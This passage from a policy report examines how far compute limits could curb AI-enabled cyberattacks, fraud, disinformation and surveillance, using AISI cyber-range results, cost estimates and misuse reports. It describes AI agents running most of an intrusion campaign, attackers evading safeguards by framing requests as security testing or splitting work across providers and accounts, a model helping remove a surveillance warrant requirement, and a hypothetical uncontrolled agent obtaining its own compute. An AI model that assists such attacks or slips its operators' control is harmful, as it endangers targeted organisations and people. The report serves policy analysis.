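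Compute is probably no more necessary for chemical weapons than for biological ones, since chemical weapons long predate AI and advice about them would take just as little inference. But this conclusion rests mostly on analogy. The trial by Hong and colleagues included only biological tasks, and the Epoch figures count small-molecule models but don't measure whether more compute makes them more useful for weapons. Chemical models have also received less regulatory attention. Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences but none for models trained on chemical data, so the developer of a small-molecule model would not have had to report it until its training passed 10²⁶ operations.

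## How far compute limits cyberattacks

Nearly every step of a cyberattack takes place on computers, so an AI model that can operate software may be able to carry out the attack itself, whereas it can only advise on the physical work that biological and chemical attacks require. A cyberattacker mainly needs skill, time, a way into the target's network and inference compute to run the model. As AI takes over more of the skilled work, inference compute becomes a larger share of what the attacker still needs. A limit on compute might therefore be better suited to cyberattacks than to biological weapons, depending on how much compute an attack takes and whether attackers need the newest models.

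### What AI can take over

An attacker typically picks a target, looks for weaknesses, breaks in and works towards more valuable systems. The attacker then steals data, locks it for ransom or disrupts the victim's operations, and must avoid detection until the attack is finished. A shortage of skilled people has usually limited the number of attacks, because a small team can manage only a few intrusions at a time.

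In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations at once, according to a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work. If that figure measures labour, the same team could handle five to ten times as many targets as before.

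*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case in which a criminal with limited technical skill used a coding agent against 17 organisations in a month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. Both accounts come originally from Anthropic. The company could see what its customers were doing, but outsiders can't easily check its estimate of how much the AI did alone.

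### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures these abilities on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take full control of the network. Anterola and colleagues used this attack for their proposed cyber threshold, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

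In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did considerably better and also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment, which the first version had failed.

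AISI had planted weaknesses in both networks, and no one was defending either of them. AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with automated protection on its computers and no planted route in. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

| Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
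| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI reports one more success for GPT-5.5 than Anterola and colleagues do, but this difference means little with only ten attempts per model.

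The two Astra models devised and tested their own ideas for getting through the network, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ways the test made their task easier: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, cautioned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

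OpenAI had already named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. According to a January 2026 summary of OpenAI's policy by Jackson and colleagues, a model is "High" risk if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It is "Critical" if it can develop, without human help, working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a broad goal. AISI's later test fits the second Critical criterion fairly well, since the models received an objective and no instructions for reaching it, though the target was simulated.

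### How success grows with inference

A model's success in these tests depends heavily on how many tokens it can use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI produced with the security testing company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If this pattern continued, reaching 60% would take around 2.4 billion tokens.

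Attackers gain less from each extra token they use on a difficult target, so they may do better to move on to an easier one. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $85 and three in ten succeed, the cost per success is about $283. A larger budget lowers this figure at first because more attempts succeed, but eventually raises it because the model keeps using tokens on attempts that have already failed.

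Some attacks also need a minimum amount of inference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Across its cyber tasks and a set of software engineering tasks, the compute an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week of it. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to about 14 hours.

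In principle, a provider could have stopped every successful attempt on The Last Ones by cutting customers off at 30 million tokens. That many tokens cost about $25 at the price AISI gives for Claude Opus 4.6, so the limit would also interrupt programmers who leave a coding agent running on a large project. An attacker could avoid the limit by splitting the work between accounts. The minimum number of tokens needed for a successful attempt may also fall, because AISI finds that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens.

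### The cost of one attack and of ten thousand

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. Every run succeeded, so the cost per attempt is also the cost per success. The following example extends these figures to larger campaigns. OpenAI does not publish the size of its leading models, so the example uses DeepSeek V4-Pro's 98 billion FLOP per token, with H100 chips assumed to run at 40% utilisation.

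| Targets | Price | Computing time on one H100 | H100s to finish in 30 days | H100s to attack every target at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $168 | 5 hours | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| 100 | $16,800 | 21 days | Less than 1 | 33 |
| 10,000 | $1.68 million | 5.7 years | 70 | 3,300 |

These figures count only arithmetic, not the chips needed to hold the model in memory. The example assumes that every network resembles Zero Energy, every attempt succeeds, the average run uses as much compute as the median run, and nobody intervenes. It also counts every token as new work, although agents often reuse stored results for text they have already processed, which would lower the total. But chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, and at 10% utilisation, four times as many chips would be needed.

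The largest campaign in the table takes about 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train V4-Pro. A limit on inference compute would not restrict an attack on one target. An attacker with 10,000 targets and a month to attack them would need between 70 and 280 chips, depending on utilisation, which is well below the 1,000-chip orders that Heim used to identify very large customers. A limit would start to matter if the attacker wanted to attack all 10,000 at once, perhaps to exploit a new flaw before victims install the fix. That would take between 3,300 and 13,000 chips.

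A rule strict enough to restrict slower campaigns would affect much smaller customers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave 16 H100s undeclared, and even these have just enough memory to run a leading open-weight model. They could in theory power about 2,300 of these attacks a month, or about 570 at the lower utilisation.

Price is not much of an obstacle either. A single ransom payment of $500,000 would cover nearly 3,000 attempts. Even if only 7% of attempts succeeded, each success would cost about $2,400, which is little compared with what a criminal might earn from a large company. An attacker could spend less by using a cheap model to look for promising targets and the expensive one only on those.

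### A lead of four to seven months

The example assumes that the attacker can use Astra without its safeguards, as AISI did. Most attackers would need to bypass them or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 how long that wait might be. It found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

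The estimate depends on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not a leading model even then. AISI warns that the estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

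A separate assessment that month by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was well behind the leading American models at developing attacks on known software flaws. But it was ahead of GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI says comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027. A control that reaches only closed models would therefore give defenders a head start of a few months.

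Once a capable open-weight model is available, attacks may also become much cheaper. In AISI's comparison, a 100-million-token run at the developers' advertised prices cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. If a future model had Astra's ability at V4-Pro's price, the 10,000 attacks in the example would cost about $8,700 instead of $1.68 million.

A training-compute threshold can also miss a model that is useful for cyberattacks. V4-Pro's main training run was just below the European Union's threshold, yet the model was only five months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks.

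### One well-defended target

Compute affects a single serious intrusion mainly through training. A criminal group that wants to break into one well-protected company can easily pay for the inference, but it needs a model good enough to find a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successors always did, so keeping the newest models away from this group could prevent the attack.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cyber range at a median cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took little more than a third as long. This gives some support for a cap on training compute, but the test does not show that extra training compute made the difference, because OpenAI may also have improved its data and methods.

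An attacker could also make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs roughly 25 times more inference to get the same performance. If that ratio held here, an attack would cost about $4,200 instead of $168, which a group pursuing one valuable target would pay. But the estimate may not apply to the hardest attacks. MIRI finds that larger models gain more from each token on long, difficult tasks, and that the best results still require both training and inference compute.

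A state intelligence service is harder to stop with any compute control. It may have its own chips, it could steal a model, and it already employs people who can break into well-defended networks without AI. A training cap might make its operations more expensive or less frequent, but would be unlikely to prevent any particular one.

### Many targets at once

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that sophisticated attacks may soon be "bottlenecked primarily by processing power" rather than by the number of skilled people. If they are right, inference compute would become the scarce input for campaigns against thousands of organisations, and limiting it would directly reduce the scale of those campaigns. The cost example suggests that compute would be the main constraint only in very large or very fast campaigns.

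Recent attacks show that criminals can already operate at considerable scale with cheap models. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a tool built for authorised security testing that attackers have used since at least August. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses. The FBI said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, and most of the attacks involved ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

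The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's smaller, cheaper Flash models. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the bureau attributes this to the models' reasonable ability, low cost and lack of obvious safeguards when the user presents the request as security testing. ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as old services and supplier portals. Attackers don't need the best model to target those, so a limit on frontier training would do little to stop these campaigns.

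The success rate of these attacks is uncertain. iAfrica reports that attackers in one campaign tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments through a compromised supplier, and that a security company confirmed at least 162 break-ins, or about 7%. Accounts of another campaign conflict. iAfrica reports that the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says that the group breached about 140. Both attribute their figures to the security company CrowdStrike, and one may have counted attempts as successes. Either way, attackers can tolerate a low success rate because each attempt costs so little.

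Compute controls also do badly on timeliness here. The FBI says that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A cloud company that reviews unusual chip use once a day would be too late to stop them. A model provider has a better chance because it can examine requests as they arrive, and Anthropic detected GTG-1002 on its own service. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers are starting to divide their work among several models and companies, so that no single provider sees enough to recognise the attack. No provider would see anything if the attacker ran an open-weight model on private hardware.

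### Agents that need their own computing

An agent that attacked networks for months would need chips or paid access to a model throughout. Its operator might provide this, but if the operator had lost control of it, the agent would have to obtain compute itself, perhaps by renting from small suppliers or taking over other people's machines. This threat depends more on compute than the others do, because cutting off the supply would stop the agent.

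The amounts of money and compute are still modest. At the pace of the Zero Energy runs, one agent working without a break would cost about $7,900 a month and use roughly a third of an H100. A thousand copies would cost $7.9 million a month and use about 330 chips, or 1,300 at 10% utilisation. A large group of agents might therefore be noticed because of its bills or its demand for chips, but a few dozen could run on the 16 chips that the draft treaty would leave undeclared.

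Authorities have more time to act in this case. An intrusion that lasts three hours leaves almost no chance to intervene, but an agent that operates for months has to keep paying for computing, and a provider can refuse at any point. Customer checks would help only if most providers applied them and attackers could not steal access. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon observed people using ARTEX with stolen credentials for AI services, which gave them the inference they needed to find and steal more credentials.

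There is much less evidence for this threat than for the other two. AISI's ranges test whether a model can break into a network, which is a different skill from keeping itself supplied with money and computing for months. The Amazon case involved human attackers, though it shows how an operation could pay for its own inference.

### Defenders run the same workloads

Companies hire security testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. The testers' agents explore systems, try to exploit flaws and use large numbers of tokens, as an attacker's do. ARTEX's developer says he intended it only for authorised testing. A cloud company that sees only chip-hours cannot distinguish an attack from a test the target has paid for, or from ordinary programming.

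A general limit on inference might even hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one way in and can give up on difficult targets, but a defender has to examine every exposed system and repeat the work after each update. The NCSC now urges organisations to find and fix flaws within hours, which will be hard for large ones without a lot of automated help.

Some defensive work depends less on compute. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested models on 39 attack challenges and on 31 questions about past break-ins, which the models had to answer by searching security records. Raising DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attack challenge increased its success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. On the investigations, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The models that did best on the investigations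 used their search tools selectively rather than simply working for longer.

On these tasks, a limit on inference compute would hinder attackers more than investigators. But defence also includes finding flaws before an attacker does, which is much the same task as attacking and presumably benefits from extra compute in the same way. The investigation questions were also old and public, so some models may have learned the answers during training.

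In the same study, safeguards that respond to the content of a request were much better at separating attack challenges from investigations. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack challenges, but only 5 of 93 attempts at the investigations. These safeguards are still crude, because they would have refused a lawful tester just as they would a criminal. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none of the attack challenges and solved most of them for about $1.45 each.

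## How far compute limits fraud, disinformation and surveillance

Scams and propaganda consist mostly of text, images and speech, which small models can produce on hardware that anyone can buy. A limit on compute therefore does little against them. Its effect on surveillance depends on the scale. Watching a few thousand known dissidents takes hardly any compute, but reading the messages of an entire population could occupy thousands of chips.

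### How much compute a campaign takes

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from RAND, estimated the compute needed for four kinds of campaign. A campaign of 1,000 posts and one of a million need very different amounts, and nobody can say in advance how much harm either would do. Puri therefore based the simulations on misuse that had already happened:

| Campaign | Real events behind it | What Puri simulated |
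|---|---|---|
| Scam emails to a company's staff | Ubiquiti, an American network equipment maker, lost more than $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails over 15 to 30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets on the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts over 15 to 30 days |
| Sexual extortion | People downloaded DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images, about 95,000 times in a week in 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images over 50 to 100 days |
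| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Many reported scams, none in particular | One spoken reply within 1 to 2 seconds |

The next step was to divide each campaign into text, image and audio tasks. A scam call, for example, needs one model to transcribe the victim's words, another to compose an answer and a third to speak it in the cloned voice. Puri ran small open models on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, and counted the operations for each task. The speed an offender needs is then:

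required speed = (FLOP for text + images + speech recognition + speech synthesis) ÷ time available

Puri made a similar calculation for how fast the chip must move data in and out of memory.

The details of a campaign are uncertain, so Puri used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from set ranges. The ranges included 2 billion to 30 billion parameters for the language models and 50 to 100 tokens for the posts. Puri took the middle 95% of the results, then multiplied the upper end by ten to allow for extra work, such as researching victims, and divided the lower end by ten to allow for more efficient software.

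Ten V100s would provide more compute than even the upper estimate for any of the campaigns. Puri says that a cluster of this size costs only thousands of dollars second-hand, and American export controls do not cover the chip. But the phone fraud estimate covers only one conversation at a time. A criminal call centre that held 1,000 conversations at once, with a 30-billion-parameter model producing 30 tokens a second for each, would need a larger but still small cluster of about 18 H100s at 10% utilisation for the text alone.

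The inference formula suggests that disinformation also needs little compute. Using a 30-billion-parameter model to write 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each takes 2 × 30 billion × 5 million, or 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do this in about 13 minutes. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is some thirty million times higher, but it offers little protection here mainly because it measures training compute, and the person generating the posts uses only inference.

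### Ordinary work takes as much

A government might respond by setting a much lower limit that also covered inference. To see who else this would affect, Puri estimated the compute for five ordinary uses of AI:

| Ordinary use | Puri's estimate in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing eight hours of calls at a call centre with 20 staff | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's email for scams at a company of 1,000 people | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
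| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation system once | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

Puri concludes that each of these needs more compute than any of the campaigns. The estimates don't support such a strong claim, since the 100,000 posts would take far more compute than the call centre or the email screening. The email figure seems too low, because 1,000 employees each receiving 100 emails of 100 tokens makes 10 million tokens, but Puri's calculation uses 800,000. Correcting this gives about 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the posts would still take 30 times as much.

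The weaker conclusion that harmful and lawful uses overlap in compute still holds, and that overlap is enough to make a limit fail on selectivity. A limit spares lawful users only if most of them need less compute than offenders do. Any limit low enough to stop the 100,000 posts would also stop someone from training the recommendation system, and might stop the protein research. The company that screens its email would reach the limit in about a month. A firm of 300 people would reach it in a single day if each of them asked a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro ten questions and got 1,000-token answers.

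The authority would have to look at content to tell these users apart, and even that might not be enough. Puri points out that a phone scam script can sound very similar to an honest telemarketing script.

### Whether small models are good enough

All the models in the simulation have 30 billion parameters or fewer, and Puri accepts that nobody has fully proven that models of this size could carry out the campaigns. If they can't yet, Puri expects they soon will be able to, because the model size needed for a given test score fell about tenfold in a year.

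The evidence that small models can produce convincing fakes is fairly good for images and speech. In one experiment that Puri cites, people identified fake faces made by a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Listeners detected synthetic speech from lightweight models at a similar rate. For text, Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones.

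A much larger study found that a model's size does matter, though less than how developers refine it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for political positions in conversations with nearly 77,000 British adults. They measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers took to be equal in training compute, differed by 3.5 points because of later refinement.

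These results allow a rough estimate of a training cap's effect. The researchers put GPT-4.5 at about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and measured its persuasive effect at 10.5 points. On their trend line, a model at the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 3.7 points less persuasive. This would be a real reduction, but better refinement could cancel most of it. The researchers found no reliable link between compute and persuasion among the models that companies had refined themselves.

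They also improved a small model directly. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is below both the European threshold and the draft treaty's cap. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9 when a scoring model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, with about a fiftieth of the estimated training compute. However, the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 conversations. An offender copying the method without a large model would need a substitute for the scoring model, as well as people to practise on.

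The most striking results on persuasion come from frontier models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and the University of Oxford, compared such models with laypeople, elite debaters and professional fundraisers. The debaters included four world champions, chose their own topics and could win up to £1,000, but the models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

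The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims.

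Small models can also write quickly and make many claims, true or false, so they might share some of this advantage. The study tested only frontier models, so it can't show whether small models do. Its results also don't apply directly to Puri's disinformation campaign, which consists of short posts. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model.

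### What offenders run short of

Puri measures the compute needed to make content, but a campaign also has to reach people and deceive them. The simulation of the Ubiquiti fraud assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts that will send the messages. Getting those accounts may well be the hardest part. The real fraud took place in 2015, years before language models could write convincing emails, so it did not need them.

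AI mainly helps fraudsters win trust and write to more people at once. To make more money from the extra conversations, they also need more accounts that can receive payments, and the bank checks described earlier apply to those accounts.

Disinformation requires accounts that platforms don't remove, a way to get posts in front of real people, and readers who believe the posts. Large-scale persuasion takes little compute compared with the amount of the audience's time it takes. In the 2026 experiments, a model wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, or roughly 2,500 tokens. A model of V4-Pro's size would need about 17 hours on one H100 to write its side of 100,000 such conversations, not counting the compute to read the other side's messages. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so the audience would have to spend around 23,000 hours on them.

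Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they acknowledge that such long conversations are hard to reproduce elsewhere. They also think that how many people see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A political campaign would therefore have to reach people repeatedly, or shortly before they vote. This fading matters much less to a fraudster, who needs the victim's trust only until the payment goes through.

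In recent operations, the obstacle has often been distribution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a person in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false news stories and 1,500 image prompts. Even at 1,000 tokens per item, a model of V4-Pro's size could have written all this in about 14 minutes on one H100. Matching videos appeared on three social media platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. In Malaysia, a company sold election manipulation as a service and ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Anthropic found no sign that this operation had spread to genuine communities either.

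Russian state media had less trouble because they already had an audience. Their staff and contractors used Claude to write articles and scripts, some of which went out on established channels, including at least one live broadcast. But one post Anthropic could trace had only about 2,000 views. These cases are a selection of the operations Anthropic caught, and Anthropic could not always see what happened on other platforms. More successful operations may exist, but their success would probably depend more on access to an audience than on extra compute.

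### Watching a few people or everyone

Puri concedes that limits on compute could help against harms that grow with scale, giving mass surveillance and automated drone swarms as examples. Surveillance usually involves collecting data, picking out people of interest and then acting against them, for instance by questioning them, arresting them or putting pressure on their relatives. Agencies have often collected more than their staff could read. AI eases this staff shortage, and the compute needed depends mainly on how much material the agency wants to read.

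The cases in Anthropic's report mostly concern people whom governments already wanted to watch. A Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 posts and named 39 opposition accounts. At 50 tokens per post, a model of V4-Pro's size could process all of those posts in about half an hour on one H100. A limit on compute would not prevent work on this scale.

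The new tools replace expertise as well as reading time. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models can now do some intelligence tasks that only a few highly trained people could do before. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) concludes that better models are making it easier for governments to spy on dissidents, journalists and activists.

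According to Anthropic, a single consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can also produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement for doing so. The consultant used Claude mainly for engineering. Writing the software takes the same compute whether the platform monitors a thousand phones or 25 million, so a compute limit would not have made the larger system any harder to build than a smaller one.

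Compute matters if an agency wants a language model to read everything it collects. The figures below cover text alone, assume H100s running at 40% utilisation, and use invented amounts of text. A thousand tokens is about 750 words, and 10,000 tokens is roughly 50 minutes of speech.

| Population | Tokens per person per day | H100s with a model of V4-Pro's size | H100s with an 8-billion-parameter model |
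|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 1,000 | 72 | 12 |
| 25 million | 10,000 | 720 | 120 |
| 1.4 billion | 1,000 | 4,000 | 660 |
| 1.4 billion | 10,000 | 40,000 | 6,600 |

Each additional camera adds to the compute that surveillance needs. Detecting objects in one image takes 80 billion FLOP, according to Puri. At one image per second from each camera, a million cameras would need about 200 H100s, and ten million would need about 2,000.

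In the largest of these systems, a shortage of chips would force the agency to read less or use a weaker model. A compute limit would work better here than against the other harms in this chapter, since halving the number of chips would roughly halve the amount of material the agency could process. But the agency could reduce the number of chips it needs. For example, if a small model read everything and passed only the most suspicious 1% to the large one, the 40,000 chips in the table would fall to about 7,000. A poor country of 25 million people could manage with a dozen. The limit would also have to apply to inference.

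The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations* reports that people in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones that would choose targets and coordinate. As with Lakana 360, the compute needed to write the software does not grow with the number of drones. Running it does take more compute for each extra drone, but small onboard processors can supply this. At Puri's figure of 80 billion FLOP per image, examining 30 images a second takes about a four-hundredth of an H100's peak speed. Restrictions on large data-centre chips would not affect such processors, and restrictions on the processors themselves would affect many ordinary electronic devices. A larger swarm is more dangerous, but a shortage of aircraft and operators may limit its size well before compute does.

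### Governments with their own chips

Reading a whole population's messages requires continuous access to telephone networks, internet providers or official databases. Governments can get this access by law or by force, while a private group would have to break in or bribe someone. States, or companies working for them, therefore carry out most mass surveillance. A state can also buy chips, build data centres or order a domestic cloud company to provide computing capacity.

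Most compute controls are weaker against state surveillance because a government is unlikely to enforce a limit against its own intelligence service. Pressure would have to come from abroad, mainly through export controls, which are more likely to constrain a system that needs 40,000 chips than one that needs 72. Delays matter less than they do for fraud, because surveillance goes on for years. A shortage of new chips would still limit its growth, although chips already in the country would keep working.

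Security services that have chips sometimes use foreign AI models instead. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies operated 16 Claude accounts, although Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran. Chinese police and state security offices also used Claude, perhaps because it was better or more convenient than the domestic alternatives. Anthropic banned these users, but its safeguards had failed to stop some of their work before then. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people but helped with many of the tools they used for surveillance.

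A ban also does not disable finished software. One of the Iranian units had deployed a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected people's identities from social networks. Deleting the unit's accounts would not remove the extension from its computers. A state that loses access to Claude can fall back on an open-weight model.

Customer checks could work better against the companies that sell surveillance than against the governments that buy it, because a contractor without its own data centre has to rent a model or chips. Anthropic, for example, banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for a commercial intelligence company with government customers. It caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets.

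## Whether a training threshold keeps its reach as models get cheaper and spread

A training threshold is a number of operations, but the number needed for a given ability keeps falling. Training a program to classify pictures from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A threshold that covers every dangerous model when a government adopts it may therefore miss some a few years later, even if nobody tries to evade it.

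### How the leaders' head start becomes a warning

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how abilities spread as training gets cheaper. Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better methods get more performance out of each operation. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount gets a better model.

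Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large AI company, a medium-sized one and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some dangerous ability. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to do so first, followed by the medium-sized company and eventually the individual. By the time the medium-sized company has caught up, the large one may have found a second, more dangerous ability.

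The delay between the first arrival and the later ones gives defenders a period of warning. If each developer's compute stays constant and all of them have the same methods, its length follows from the ratio of their compute:

warning in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

If efficiency triples every year, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute is 4.2 years behind. By the time the follower reaches the leader's starting point, the leader can do with the same compute what would have taken a hundred times as much at the start. Cheaper chips shorten the warning time for a follower with a fixed dollar budget. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, as in the estimate cited earlier, the lag falls from 4.2 years to 3.2.

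Governments can use this time to have the leading companies test their models and report what they find, and defenders can use the best models to repair software. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz add that governments may sometimes want to gain more time by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. But a better model does not always provide a defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

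The warning can also be shorter than the formula suggests. A developer may not notice a dangerous ability until long after release, so part of the warning period passes before anyone knows it has begun. Thieves may also copy the model. In some fields the leaders run out of room to improve, which gives latecomers time to catch up completely. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

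Other trends lengthen the time that smaller developers need to catch up with leading companies. Leading companies have increased their spending much faster than other developers have. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computation to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. It also published far less about how it built GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2, which makes its methods harder to copy.

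Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general models, but they make an exception for some specialised models. The first AlphaFold, which predicted protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. If a model that needed so little compute turned out to be dangerous, small laboratories could train it as soon as large companies could, and there would be no warning period.

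### Competing estimates of efficiency

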